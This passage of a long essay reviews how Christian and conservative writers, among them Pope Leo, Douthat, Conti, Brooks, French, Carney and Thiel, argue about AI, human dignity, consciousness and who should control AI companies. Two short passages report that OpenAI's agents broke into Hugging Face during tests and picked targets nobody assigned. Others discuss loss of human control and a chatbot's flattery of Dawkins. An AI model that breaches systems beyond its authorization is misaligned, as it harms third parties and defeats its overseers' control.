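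The argument has no bearing on how likely a disaster is, and one part of it could make readers complacent. Even if AI only imitates certain functions of human intelligence, as Leo claims, it can still be dangerous. A chess program beats every grandmaster without understanding anything about kings or war. An AI agent wouldn't have to understand the meaning of a power station to shut one down, and if it has no conscience, that is another reason to worry about what it might do.

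Leo does discuss alignment. He writes that we can't be satisfied with "merely calling for the moralization of machines," because people must also be free to debate the ethical frameworks that developers use and to hold them to shared standards of social justice. This is a good point about the concentration of power, since an AI that perfectly obeyed one company could still threaten everyone outside it. But engineers can't yet reliably make a powerful system follow a chosen set of values, and until they can, agreeing on the right values doesn't help much.

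### Two kinds of humanism

Leo also warns against seeking transcendence through earthly means instead of faith. Palladium connects this warning with the serpent's promise in Genesis that Adam and Eve would be like gods, which was also the basis of Noonan's Eden column. The magazine sees a deep conflict behind the friendly scene with Olah. The Church's humanism rests on the dignity of limited, mortal beings. Silicon Valley has what the magazine calls a Promethean humanism, after the Titan who stole fire from the gods, in which people show their greatness by overcoming limits through ingenuity and struggle.

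The two have a common history, which Palladium begins with Pico della Mirandola, the Renaissance philosopher who wrote the *Oration on the Dignity of Man*. The pope at the time stopped him from delivering it because of accusations of heresy. The magazine also cites Francis Bacon, who wanted science to bring "the relief of man's estate." Its modern example is Amodei, who hopes medicine will advance quickly enough for most people now alive to live as long as they want, though he adds that this may not be biologically possible.

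The two humanisms disagree about whether death and weakness are only obstacles, or whether accepting them is part of living well. Both can welcome medicine that prolongs life. The Catholic Church runs thousands of hospitals, and a priest has no quarrel with a drug that gives a patient another twenty years. But the disagreement can affect how much risk people will take. About 60 million people die every year, so someone who thinks AI could soon cure aging may regard each year of delay as an enormous loss of life, while someone who expects eternal life from God has less reason to hurry. People without faith also have reason to be cautious, since anyone who hopes to live for centuries has a great deal to lose if AI kills everyone first.

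Palladium's concern is a loss of human control that everybody might survive, rather than lost customs or extinction. It says that in all past wars and revolutions, no beings more intelligent than humans ever threatened humanity's power to decide what happens in the world. It reads Leo as requiring that AI remain under human political authority, and it asks whether his warning will be enough.

Christians might dispute the claim that such beings are new. In their tradition, people have always shared creation with angels, who are far more intelligent than humans and some of whom are hostile. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas taught that, in intellect, angels are more fully in God's image than humans are, but he didn't conclude that people should make way for them. Christians therefore have a precedent for thinking about superior minds without giving up human dignity, though not for building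 such minds.

### Dawkins, Claude and what consciousness is for

Leo places human dignity in the soul, which raises the question of whether a machine could have a mind like ours. Douthat took up that question in May 2026, while still waiting for the encyclical. The biologist Richard Dawkins, one of the world's best-known atheists, had written an essay for UnHerd about his conversations with Anthropic's Claude, which he renamed "Claudia." Dawkins set out to test whether it seemed conscious, and readers mocked him for being so impressed by its flattery. Douthat thought parts of the essay read more like an account of a seduction than a scientific assessment, but also thought it raised a serious problem for materialists, who believe the mind is entirely physical.

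If Claude is conscious, its developers made a conscious mind without knowing what consciousness is or where it comes from. Douthat compares this to Kevin Costner's character in *Field of Dreams* building a baseball diamond in a cornfield and seeing dead players walk onto it. If Claude is capable but not conscious, then intelligence doesn't require consciousness, and it is hard to say why evolution gave us any. A creature that calculated and spoke but had no inner experience, which philosophers call a zombie, should have survived just as well. Dawkins suggested that our inner experience might be an "ornament."

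A materialist can accept the first possibility more easily than Douthat implies, because people often make things they don't understand. Bakers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew it was alive, and parents have always produced conscious children without a theory of consciousness. A Catholic would say that God supplies the child's soul, but Dawkins wouldn't, and in his view evolution made minds without understanding anything. If a conscious machine appeared unexpectedly, this would show how ignorant its makers were and raise the question of whether they were making it suffer, but it wouldn't show that anything supernatural had happened.

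The second possibility is more troublesome, but it doesn't mean consciousness is useless. Consciousness may be how animal brains achieve something that a computer achieves by other means, just as birds must flap their wings to fly and airplanes don't. Claude also had a great advantage over our ancestors, because it learned from an immense amount of writing by people who were already conscious.

Dawkins's own answer is less secure. Some traits serve no purpose, such as the redness of blood, which is a side effect of the iron compound that carries oxygen. But pain and pleasure seem too well matched to our needs to be purposeless. The psychologist William James pointed out in 1890 that if feelings had no effect on behavior, it would be a strange coincidence that burns hurt and food tastes good. So Douthat is right that materialists have an unsolved problem, though it long predates chatbots.

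Douthat didn't claim to have proved that God exists. He described three possible futures for religion. In one, AI persuades people that their own minds are just computers, and atheism spreads. In another, people find consciousness more mysterious than ever, and religion attracts those who want to insist that humans are special. He saw the most evidence for a third future between these two, in which AI leaves many people unsure about fundamental questions. He found this uncertainty in Silicon Valley, where people who aren't sure what they are building try Buddhist metaphysics or consult priests.

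Leo's encyclical, published soon afterward, is compatible with either side of the dilemma, even though he plainly thinks AI has no understanding. Aquinas believed animals have sensations but don't bear God's image in the way people do. If a machine turned out to have feelings, Christians could say the same about it. They might owe it some kindness without having to regard it as a person.

In the column, Douthat argued that if flattery can win over a professional skeptic like Dawkins, many other people will treat a stronger AI with supernatural awe, as the ancients treated an oracle. He didn't go on to discuss safety, but such awe would make loss of control more likely, because people who revere a system are less inclined to check its work and may resist anyone who tries to switch it off.

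### The extinction of customs, faiths and peoples

A year earlier, in his column *An Age of Extinction is Coming, Here’s How to Survive* (2025), Douthat had borrowed the idea of a bottleneck from evolutionary biology, where it means a period of intense pressure that only part of a population survives. He thinks digital technology is forcing all of human culture through such a bottleneck. In his account, students struggle to read anything longer than a paragraph. Local newspapers, mainline Protestant churches and clubs like the Elks are fading. Young people are less likely to marry and have children, and whole nations will shrink as a result.

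Unlike a plague, this bottleneck works largely through people's choices, which Douthat explains in three stages. In the first, substitution, dating apps replace bars and churches, and texting replaces time with friends. In the second, distraction, people choose these often worse substitutes because they are easier and more addictive and seem less risky. Swiping through photographs is less likely to lead to marriage than talking to someone, but nobody has to face rejection in person. In the third, people come to feel that ordinary life is obsolete. A mayor's race looks trivial beside whatever the president did that day, and a young person in rural Japan or provincial Italy may conclude that history is happening somewhere else.

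AI would strengthen every stage by offering artificial companions and colleagues, supplying endless entertainment, and deepening the feeling that human beings are superfluous. But Douthat separates this from the fear that AI will kill everyone. He writes that "unless the true A.I. doomsayers are correct," there will still be families, religions and great books in 2100, and the question is how many. He is mostly describing cultural loss, though he also mentions a "literal die-off," meaning that populations will shrink because people have too few children. Some small nations could disappear that way, but by his own reasoning humanity as a whole would not, because some groups would come through the bottleneck and go on having children. The Amish, who are very deliberate about which technologies they accept, double in number about every twenty years.

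Some of the losses he lists began too early for the internet to have caused them. In the 1970s, birth rates in Japan and West Germany fell below the level that keeps a population stable, and mainline churches in America have been losing members since the 1960s. Phones may well have made these declines worse, but taking them away wouldn't bring back the families and congregations of 1955.

Douthat tells readers to be "a little bit fanatical" about what they love. He urges them to have the child, practice the religion, learn the language and read the book, and he closes with the command from Deuteronomy to choose life. The revival of Hebrew is a good precedent. For centuries almost nobody spoke it as a first language, and it was revived because a small number of people in the late nineteenth century insisted on raising their children in it. Douthat also warns against several false rescues.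 An authoritarian government might try to solve depopulation with artificial wombs, and some people may welcome the disappearance of ordinary humans because they expect hybrids of humans and AI to inherit the earth.

Personal determination has limits even against cultural loss. A teenager who gives up her phone alone may only lose touch with her friends, whereas a rule for the whole school would give her someone to talk to at lunch. Determination is no help against literal extinction, because a family that goes to church and reads aloud every evening is as exposed to an engineered virus as the family next door. Conversely, a treaty that kept superintelligence from ever being built would do nothing about TikTok.

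### Whether the pope should have called for resistance

The encyclical disappointed people who wanted the pope to oppose AI outright. Gregory Conti, who teaches at Princeton, made their case in Compact's *What Pope Leo Should Have Said About AI*. He accused Leo of "inevitabilism," the assumption that generative AI is here to stay and that we must learn to live with it. Leo had set out to protect the human person in the age of AI. Conti asked why we should concede that such an age exists when the public had been using large language models for less time than a presidential term, and he suggested an age of resistance instead. He also complained that Leo dwelt too much on historical continuity, was not specific enough and showed a little of the technocratic pride he condemned in others.

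Conti has identified a real choice, though Leo's defenders could say that a pope should teach principles and can leave the details to legislators. By calling AI a "valuable tool that requires vigilance," Leo decides in advance that people should keep it.

Douthat answered in June 2026 with *When is it wrong to use artificial intelligence?*, in which he shared some of the disappointment. He thought Leo could have said more about how strange AI is, how it challenges the belief that humans are exceptional, and why it inspires both messianic hopes and "apocalyptic fears." But he thought a papal call for mass resistance would have come too late, because AI had already brought too much wealth and involved too many institutions for anyone to root it out. He also thought it would have come too early because, as he has argued since 2023, people restrain a technology only after they have seen the harm.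 His new example was the movement against smartphones for children, which nobody could have started in 2010.

These two claims are hard to reconcile. If AI is already too entrenched to remove, it will be even more entrenched by the time its harms are undeniable, so the right moment to act will never come. But entrenched technologies can sometimes be removed. Oil companies began adding lead to gasoline in the 1920s, and eventually nearly every car in the world depended on it. Governments still got rid of it, though the last country to stop selling it for cars did so in 2021. People can undo a bad decision about a technology if they have a century to do it and the harm is gradual. Cultural damage from chatbots may fit that pattern, but an AI that had escaped human control would probably not leave people that much time.

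Douthat has a theological reply to this worry. He writes that Christians have "good reason to trust" that God will give humanity the time it needs to tame the technology, unless this is the last temptation of all, in which case columns and encyclicals won't help much. Such a promise is hard to find in Christian teaching. Believers have lived through disasters that gave them no time to prepare, including the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population. Faith that God won't abandon humanity is compatible with a catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions of people. The Gospels also contain a warning against relying on rescue. When the devil invites Jesus to jump from the top of the Temple because angels will catch him, Jesus refuses to put God to the test.

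Douthat appeals to providence but still advises people who are convinced of the existential dangers to support "incremental regulation and increased political awareness," even if they would prefer a sweeping moratorium. This goes further than his advice earlier in the year to pay more attention, though he addresses it to people who already believe in the danger and doesn't propose a particular law. The advice is sensible if small steps make larger ones easier. For example, an agency that begins by collecting safety reports will have trained staff and legal powers if Congress later tells it to stop a dangerous training run. But small steps could also persuade voters that someone has dealt with the problem, and then the advice would be poor.

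### Naming particular sins

For people who fear cultural harm, Douthat recommends moral condemnation of particular uses. He was responding partly to an essay in The Atlantic, *There Is Already a Word for the Deep Moral Failures of AI* (Harper, 2026), in which Harper wrote that he kept reaching for the word "sin," though it embarrassed him, because nothing else seemed strong enough for companies that market digital girlfriends to lonely people. Douthat agreed with the word but wanted critics to say exactly what the sin was. He thought they should tell students that using AI to cheat is gravely wrong, and treat having AI write a chapter of a novel as grounds for ending the novelist's career. Leo had written that affectionate words from a chatbot could be "misleading" for "less discerning users." Douthat thought the pope should have told Catholics that treating a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend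 is a sin.

He doesn't expect this to stop AI. He wants to persuade a few people, then more, and eventually almost everyone, that certain uses are wrong, to give later rules a moral foundation. This has happened with other habits, such as drunk driving. People once joked about it, but campaigners made it shameful while legislators made the penalties harsher, and the shame and the laws reinforced each other.

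His examples are all about users, but Harper was writing about the companies that sell the product. A lonely man who talks to an artificial girlfriend every night may be doing something wrong, but the firm that designed it to keep him talking has done something worse, and to many more people. Catholic teaching can account for this, since Pope John Paul II wrote of "structures of sin," arrangements that grow out of many people's selfish acts and then make it harder for others to behave well.

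Because Douthat focuses on users, his application of this method also doesn't address catastrophic risk. No user sinned when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because the agents were running inside the company's own tests. One could extend the method to builders and say that it is gravely wrong to train a system you believe has a real chance of killing everyone. Several heads of AI laboratories have said publicly that they are taking some such chance. Noonan has in effect condemned them for it, but Douthat's list of sins leaves them out, even though they have much more power over what happens than a student writing an essay.

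### "The apocalypse is already here"

On July 13, Conti broadened his attack on AI's makers to include its critics. He praised the growing number of plans to restrain AI, from a moratorium on data centers to a treaty banning superintelligence, but objected that they dealt almost entirely with future risks. He argued that generative AI had already caused "a moral and cosmological cataclysm." In his view, humans used to be the only creatures with language and general intelligence and now share both with machines. He called widespread conversation with such machines the greatest social-psychological experiment our species has ever run.

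The apocalypse in his title is therefore cultural. He cites the industry's warnings about extinction and doesn't dismiss them, but he argues that AI will destroy Americans' way of life "even if AI does not end life on earth." He thinks its spread will make society less free, people less virtuous and culture worse. He takes Americans' dislike of AI as a sign that they still love liberty, and contrasts them with the Chinese, who are more enthusiastic about it and have not been free for a long time. That comparison proves little, because China has also grown much richer within living memory, and people who have seen technology improve their lives tend to expect further improvement.

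Leo and Conti disagree about what human dignity depends on. If it doesn't depend on ability, then a talking machine takes nothing away from it, and there has been no cosmological cataclysm. Conti thinks our place in the world did depend on being the only ones who could speak. Christian tradition gives him some support, since Aquinas located the image of God chiefly in the intellect. But Aquinas meant a power of the soul that can know and love God, and fluent conversation is weak evidence of that. Conti's point about psychology is stronger, because people who believe their worth comes from God may still feel useless when a machine does their work better.

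Conti's two demands address different dangers. He wants to limit the spread of AI that imitates human personality and competes with human writers and artists, which would protect culture but do little to stop a laboratory from building something uncontrollable. He also wants to end the pursuit of superintelligence, which would reduce the risk of literal extinction but leave today's chatbots in place, along with most of the harm he says they are already doing.

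## David Brooks, David French and Timothy Carney

### Brooks and Hofstadter's change of mind

By mid-2023, David Brooks was calling himself an "A.I. limitationist" and hoping that machines would never truly have language. He expected AI to tutor children and summarize meetings, but he thought it had no understanding, desires or body and was bad at reasoning about causes. If he was right, AI would resemble earlier information technologies and wouldn't replace people or "wake up one day wanting to conquer the world."

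Brooks thought he had an ally in Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. In 2018 Hofstadter had argued in The Atlantic that Google Translate processed text very quickly without knowing that words stand for things. Then Brooks read in a newsletter that Hofstadter had changed his mind, and he called to ask why. He described the call in his Times column of July 13, 2023. Joyce Rey's *‘Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed’*, a post on a real estate agent's website, reproduces the column in full.

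Hofstadter has long defined intelligence as the ability to find the essence of a complicated situation, which people do mostly by analogy. If you tell Brooks that you didn't read his column and he answers that he never wanted you to read it anyway, you think "sour grapes," matching his behavior to a pattern you have seen in other people. Hofstadter said that AI couldn't do this reliably two years earlier but now did it all the time, so he no longer saw how anyone could deny that it was thinking. He also believes that all thinking involves some consciousness, with a little in a bee, more in a dog and still more in an adult. He concluded that people would soon have to acknowledge some degree of consciousness in the machines.

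He told Brooks that ChatGPT was "scaring the daylights out of me." He expected humanity to become a very small phenomenon beside something far more intelligent, which we would understand no better than cockroaches understand us. He pointed out that artificial brains don't have to fit inside a skull and are improving quickly, while ours are not.

"Sour grapes" is an easy test because Aesop's fable is thousands of years old and people have applied the phrase to many situations in writing. A model could learn when to use it without grasping much about envy. A situation that nobody had written about would be a better test, and AI systems that write new software now face many such situations. Hofstadter's first step, from analogy to thinking, is therefore stronger than it was in 2023. His second step, from thinking to consciousness, depends on his own theory of the mind, which better software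 doesn't confirm.

Hofstadter's fear of AI was older than ChatGPT, although Brooks presented him as a recent convert. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a forum post that excerpts the podcast interview behind the column, notes that he had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014. A program that composed convincing imitations of Chopin had already troubled him in the 1990s. ChatGPT seems to have confirmed an old dread, which makes his alarm weaker evidence of how far AI had advanced since 2018. His reaction to the Chopin program also shows what he dreaded. Its music couldn't hurt anyone, but it may suggest that something he revered in human beings is easy to manufacture.

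### What Brooks conceded and what he kept

After the call, Brooks believed in AI's limits "a lot less fervently than I did last week." He accepted that AI might be combining human ideas in truly creative ways, and that it might be a kind of intelligence, in some ways faster than and superior to our own. He found Hofstadter's argument hard to dismiss.

But Hofstadter had not fully persuaded Brooks, who still thought of the chatbots as inanimate tools "piggybacking on human thought." Brooks argued that people build their understanding of the world from infancy, through delight, loss and moral failure, and put only some of what they learn into words, while AI gets the words without the experience behind them. He cited the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who considers AI a new way of combining what many people have written rather than a new mind. Brooks admitted that he was also being defensive.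 He wanted to build a wall around the part of the mind where emotion and desire come from, and to say that no machine would ever replicate it.

Dogs also have emotions, desires and bodies, and they learn from pain and joy. People used to distinguish themselves from animals by their reason and language, which machines now seem to share. If feeling separates us from machines and reasoning separates us from dogs, no single trait makes us unique. Brooks could reply that only humans combine the two, by living through a loss and then finding words for what it taught them. That reply is reasonable and fits his remarks about wisdom. But it explains only how people come to know things differently, and leaves largely open whether a machine could outdo them.

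Some Christians would tell Brooks to stop defending human worth by comparing human and machine abilities. Charles Camosy (2026), a Catholic moral theologian, asks in *The massive opportunity hidden inside the AI revolution* whether rationality was ever humanity's defining characteristic, now that AI has begun to surpass human reasoning. He sees the question as an opportunity. If human worth rests on the image of God instead, Brooks does not need to find abilities that machines lack, though someone who shares Brooks's attachment to the inner life may find this little comfort when a machine writes a better poem than a human.

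None of the differences that Brooks defended makes AI safe, because a system can pursue a goal without desiring it. Hofstadter mainly described people being eclipsed, not massacred. They would stop mattering much, but they could survive that for centuries. Brooks's column is about this loss of standing, and he asked for no pause or law to prevent it.

A year later, Brooks (2024) sounded calmer in *Many People Fear A.I. They Shouldn’t*. He again listed what the AI "mind" lacks, including consciousness, moral sentiments and agency. He granted that bad people would use AI to do harm but thought most people were "pretty decent" and would use it to learn and to innovate. A decent majority is some reassurance about harms that grow with the number of people who commit them, such as cheating on essays. It is much less reassuring about biological weapons, because a single group could cause a catastrophe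 even if everyone else used AI well. His claim that AI lacks agency has also held up poorly, at least in the practical sense, since companies now sell systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.

Brooks writes for The Atlantic and hosts a weekly video podcast for the magazine with support from Yale, where he began a five-year fellowship on February 1, 2026, according to Wake Forest University's *David Brooks*. Judging by his two Times columns, he is the least alarmed about catastrophe of the five writers.

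### French and the private arsenal

David French is alarmed about catastrophe and who would be responsible for it. His column "Why Are We at the Mercy of the World's Weirdest Men?" ran in the Times on November 22, 2026. RealClearPolitics listed it as *At the Mercy of the World's Weirdest Men* (2026), and the Indian newspaper DT Next (2026) reprinted it.

French grew up during the Cold War, when the superpowers had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads between them and kept many ready to launch on warning of an attack. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, he asked his parents, "Will we be OK?" Yet 2026 felt different to him, and a colleague helped him work out why. The colleague asked him to imagine that when the Cold War began, the chief executives of Lockheed, Boeing, General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas, rather than the elected government, had complete control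 of the nuclear arsenal.

The comparison is effective because Americans once faced a similar choice and made the opposite decision. In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, and gave the government ownership of all material that could fuel a bomb. Private companies later built the bombers and missiles, but Boeing never had the authority to use a warhead, and nobody at the time thought that making part of a weapon entitled a company to decide what happened to it.

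Voters could also pressure the people who did decide. French remembers *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. President Reagan saw it too, and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a class of missiles. Nobody can prove that the film changed his policy, but a president facing reelection in 1984 had to care about what frightened the public. The head of an AI company faces no election, and even his own directors may struggle to remove him. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, but he returned within a week.

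### What government control did not prevent

French recalls that the superpowers seemed to come close to open conflict at least once a decade. Governments controlled the weapons each time. Later in the month of the airliner attack, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. The United States had an elected government, and its computers still displayed a massive Soviet attack in 1979 because of a training exercise. Public control determines who must answer for a complicated system's mistakes, but it doesn't prevent them.

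Control by elected officials doesn't guarantee restraint either. In 1949 a committee of scientists under Oppenheimer advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman overruled them the following January and ordered the work to go ahead. The dispute in the fall of 2026 was at least partly similar, since Amodei was asking for a slower pace and Trump was refusing to rein AI in.

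French's own evidence shows the same difficulty. He ridicules the argument that America must build dangerous AI before China does, and he quotes a version of it that Senator Ted Cruz, whom Texans have elected three times, gave in September: "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots." French also calls the president the person most capable of controlling the executives, then reports The Washington Post's finding that Trump's stake in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had grown to between $13 million and $62 million. It was worth at most $1.3 million at the end of 2024. An official who profits from an industry is poorly placed to restrain it, but a democracy has remedies that a company's customers lack, including ethics laws, congressional investigations and the next election.

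The executives' control is also less complete than in the imaginary Cold War. In 2026 the American government placed export controls on two advanced Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. It lifted them only after the company added safeguards, according to a news video that the Washington Examiner posted with Camosy's article. Congress could go much further. The executives have so much freedom largely because elected officials have chosen not to take it away, and French could have directed more of his anger at those officials.

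French writes that the builders of the most powerful nuclear weapons had no authority to unleash them on the world, "But Musk does." Musk can certainly decide to release a model, but nobody has shown that a model available today could destroy the world, whereas everyone in 1983 knew what a warhead could do. An AI system may also do harm without an executive's order. A missile needs someone to launch it, while the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face chose targets that nobody had given them. Putting a general or a cabinet secretary in charge of those agents would not have made them follow orders.

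Literally transferring AI to the government would create another danger, because AI, unlike a warhead, is useful for governing a country. French seems aware of the general problem. He endorses five principles from a "pro-human assembly" of religious leaders, researchers and politicians that met in Washington in September. One is to avoid concentrating power. The others are to keep humans in control, protect the human experience, protect human agency and liberty, and hold AI companies accountable. He adds a commandment that Americans must never remove "the instruments of destruction from democratic control." But he doesn't say whether democratic control means public ownership, licensing or something else.

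Nuclear power offers him a better model than nuclear weapons. Private companies own and run most American reactors, but they need a federal license, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating plant and can order a shutdown. Those inspectors resemble the evaluators Amodei proposed to admit to AI companies, except that they answer to the public and have legal authority. Under a similar system for AI, the president wouldn't own the models, and executives couldn't deploy them on their own authority. The model fits AI less well in one respect, because engineers understand reactors well enough to write rules for them, while an inspector at an AI laboratory would often be watching people who couldn't explain why their system did what it did.

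### Character and accountability

Much of French's column is about the executives' character. He describes some of them as brilliant but erratic and grandiose, with no visible attachment to conventional morality, and supports this with stories about their conduct. Noonan made a similar argument in 2023, based on the character of the people building AI. French is more careful than she was to acknowledge that the industry has "good and wise people," many of whom he has met.

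French objects that the instruments of our potential destruction belong to people "we did not elect and cannot trust." These are two complaints, and they need different remedies. A company could hire more trustworthy people, but if the problem is that nobody elected them, an admirable chief executive is as objectionable as a dreadful one. French's nuclear comparison supports only the complaint that they are unelected, which is the stronger of the two. Few Americans would have let Boeing keep its own hydrogen bombs, however decent its chairman was. The stories about character do show why accountability matters, since people seldom notice that it is missing until someone needs to be restrained.

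In his best example, which combines the two, he writes that Musk appears to have hampered Ukraine's defense against Russia by giving it only intermittent access to Starlink, his satellite internet service. Whatever Musk's reasons, one unelected man had the power to affect the course of a war, and he would have had that power even if he had used it wisely.

Blaze Media's *The real AI danger is not godless machines but godless men* takes the argument from character much further. It makes its own nuclear comparison, between a responsible nation with the bomb and "genocidal maniacs" with it. It argues that technology magnifies the character of its owners, so the people training AI need to believe in a God who sets limits for them. But a believer who owns a superintelligence still answers to nobody whom voters can remove. The column asks who will oversee the overseers. French has at least the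 beginning of an answer, while an appeal to faith leaves the overseers to examine their own consciences.

Camosy (2026) is more hopeful about the people involved. In *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think*, he concedes that transhumanism, the ambition to move beyond ordinary human nature, has a foothold in the industry. But he thinks many people at the AI laboratories share the Catholic Church's vision of humanity. If he is right, "the world's weirdest men" is an unfair description of the industry as a whole. That would not weaken the case for outside control, because a company's owners can overrule well-meaning employees.

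French, who took a public stand against Trump, knows that elections don't reliably choose people of good character. He therefore wants new laws and also a change in culture, so that people stop treating technology executives as gurus and value wisdom above intelligence. He borrows Douthat's reference to the Butlerian Jihad, the revolt against thinking machines in *Dune*, but says there is no need for one, "at least not yet."

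### Carney and the loss of limits

In *Pope Leo's critique of AI isn't just for tech bros*, a Washington Examiner column on the papal encyclical, Timothy Carney (2026) calls AI merely a tool, but one that people can't be trusted with until they correct their mistaken idea of who they are. "We don't know what a person is anymore," he writes. He thinks this error was already widespread and the executives building AI are mostly taking advantage of it, so he doesn't consider them the root of the problem.

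If Carney is right, French's remedy would accomplish less than French hopes, because voters and elected officials would share the builders' error. But a society's idea of the person may take generations to change, while companies release new models every few months. Taken literally, Carney's condition would justify a longer pause than the one Noonan wanted, though calling AI merely a tool makes the matter sound much less urgent.

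Carney's September column on Wendell Berry is about living within limits rather than catastrophe. It appeared two days after Berry died at 92, having written more than 80 books from his farm in Kentucky. Carney opens with a picnic for parents in his homeschooling group, where a new friend explains a plan to save Western civilization. The friend calls it the Mullet Approach, after the haircut: "Business in the front, party in the back."

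Berry suits a writer concerned with limits. Aleteia's *The Kentucky farmer who taught me how to live* (2026) quotes his prediction that the world would next divide between those who wish "to live as creatures" and those who wish "to live as machines." A creature is born in a particular place, depends on other people, gets tired and dies. The Catholic Herald's *Wendell Berry and the freedom of limits* (2026) argues that people who escape inherited limits don't become limitless, and that they need some constraints to flourish. Marriage, for example, closes off other lives and makes a particular one possible.

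Berry also proposed a practical test for new tools in a 1987 essay explaining why he wouldn't buy a computer. A new tool should be cheaper than the old one, use less energy and do clearly better work. A person of ordinary intelligence should be able to repair it, and it should not disrupt anything good that already exists, including families and communities. Today's AI would fail most of this test. But the test was for a household deciding what to buy, and like Noonan's rule about sales, it would not apply to a model still in the laboratory.

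Even Berry found it hard to limit his use of machines. Common Dreams' *Wendell Berry* quotes a 1989 essay in which he admitted that he still flew and cut his wood with a chainsaw, though he thought speed was the only advantage of either. He feared that he wouldn't live long enough to escape his "bondage to the machines." He also knew a man who kept using a handsaw and an axe and was healthier and saner for it. Someone whose employer requires AI has less freedom than that man did, so individual restraint would need help from laws or from workplaces that agree to do without AI.

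### Three different fears

If a company built a superintelligence that reliably did what people asked and never hurt anyone, Brooks would still have lost what he wanted to protect, because the machine would surpass people at the thinking he had hoped was theirs alone. Its safety might even make the loss feel more complete, since people would consult it about everything. French would object as strongly as before if a private company owned it, but much of his objection would disappear if it belonged to a government that voters could remove. A thinker like Berry would object even then, because people who no longer had to make an effort or rely on one another would have little reason to live as creatures.

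The three fears therefore call for different responses. Licensing AI companies would meet part of French's demand for accountability, but it would not restore the human distinctiveness that Brooks fears losing. A family that keeps chatbots out of its home accepts the kind of limit Carney discusses in his column on Berry, but it does not reduce the power of the company that makes them. Catastrophic risk is central only to French's argument, and even he writes more about who should control the technology than about how to keep it under control.

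## Peter Thiel and the tech right's case against restraint

French and Noonan want to take decisions about AI away from the people building it. Peter Thiel is more afraid of whoever would make those decisions instead. On June 26, 2025, Douthat released an hour-long interview with Thiel on "Interesting Times," titled "Peter Thiel and the Antichrist." Both men are Christians, Douthat a Catholic and Thiel a Protestant, and both take seriously the idea that technology could lead to disaster. Douthat worries about what people might build, while Thiel fears that someone might come to power by promising to stop them.

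### From stagnation to the Antichrist

Thiel told Douthat that technology has stagnated for about fifty years, with AI as the main exception. He guessed that AI would matter roughly as much as the internet, but he wanted it anyway because so little else was advancing. According to Woodhouse's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, Thiel blames the slowdown on doomsayers, who he says have convinced people that science and development lead to ruin.

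In a conversation for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, Thiel said that some modern technology has an "apocalyptic dimension" and gave nuclear weapons as his example, but he objects to how people respond to such dangers. He told Douthat that their default answer to every existential risk is "one-world governance." In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, his friend and business partner Joe Lonsdale treats that remark as a strong clue to why Thiel lectures on the Antichrist.

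An ambitious ruler could exploit that response. Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I* quotes Thiel as saying that the Antichrist would take over the world by talking about Armageddon "nonstop" and telling people that science must stop. He said he could imagine a mad scientist doing this in the seventeenth century, but he thinks the Swedish climate activist Greta Thunberg is a more likely candidate today. He cites St. Paul's warning that destruction will come just when people are saying "peace and safety."

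Thiel uses "Antichrist" for a type of person as well as for one future ruler. He told the Hoover Institution that Nero was an example and Napoleon perhaps another, because the type seeks to dominate the world. Readers can therefore set the prophecy aside and still consider his political claim that fear of extinction could lead people to accept an inescapable world government that would permanently suppress technology.

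Thiel developed the idea with Sam Wolfe in *Voyages to the End of the World*, a First Things essay about the Antichrist in four works of fiction. In the comic *Watchmen*, a billionaire stages a fake alien invasion that kills millions in New York, and the frightened superpowers form a world government. The manga *One Piece* begins 800 years into the rule of such a government, which has forbidden people to study part of their history and hidden their ancestors' technology. Thiel and Wolfe think modern politics offers a choice of "Antichrist or Armageddon?" and that a Christian should answer "Neither" and pray for new miracles and new technologies. They don't explain what "neither" would mean for a dangerous technology that already exists.

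### Whether fear leads to a world government

Thiel is partly right about stagnation. Airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s, and fear of accidents helped stop the building of nuclear power plants in America. But fear is only one cause of slow progress. Governments and companies have spent enormous sums on cancer research, and few people have opposed it out of fear, yet many cancers remain deadly because the disease is hard to treat.

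Thiel is less convincing about what fear leads to, and the history he and Wolfe tell counts against them. In 1946 a film called *One World or None?* called for worldwide control of atomic energy, and Oppenheimer agreed that lasting peace required a world government. No such government followed. Thiel and Wolfe also present a speech President Kennedy gave in June 1963 as a revival of the idea. Two months later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the Cold War went on for another quarter of a century. During two generations of fear of nuclear war, governments set up hotlines, sent inspectors and signed treaties that any of them could leave.

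Thiel could answer that a world tyranny only has to succeed once. That is true, and people who fear superintelligence make the same argument about it. A permanent tyranny would ruin humanity's future, so it is itself an existential risk. Thiel is weighing one existential risk against another, and he gives no odds for either.

A treaty may not be the easiest route to world government. Woodhouse, who isn't religious, answered Thiel by citing the AI 2027 scenario. Even its better ending leaves enormous power with a few people, who wouldn't need to frighten anyone into signing a treaty. If Woodhouse is right, racing ahead with AI could produce the government that Thiel wants to prevent.

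### Douthat's questions

Douthat put a similar problem to Thiel in person. Thiel invests in AI, and Palantir sells governments software for surveillance and war. Douthat suggested that an Antichrist who used fear of technology to impose order might be glad to have the tools Thiel was building. Thiel replied that he obviously didn't think he was doing that, and Douthat agreed that it wasn't Thiel's intention.

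But Douthat had asked how somebody else might use the tools. A government keeps its surveillance system even if the people who sold it come to regret the sale. A world government that banned advanced AI would have to track chips, data centers and researchers, and Palantir's products are well suited to that work. Thiel also holds his opponents to a stricter standard than himself, one under which his own good intentions wouldn't excuse him. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, explains that Thiel regards climate activists and AI safety researchers as "legionnaires" of the Antichrist who don't know whom they are serving.

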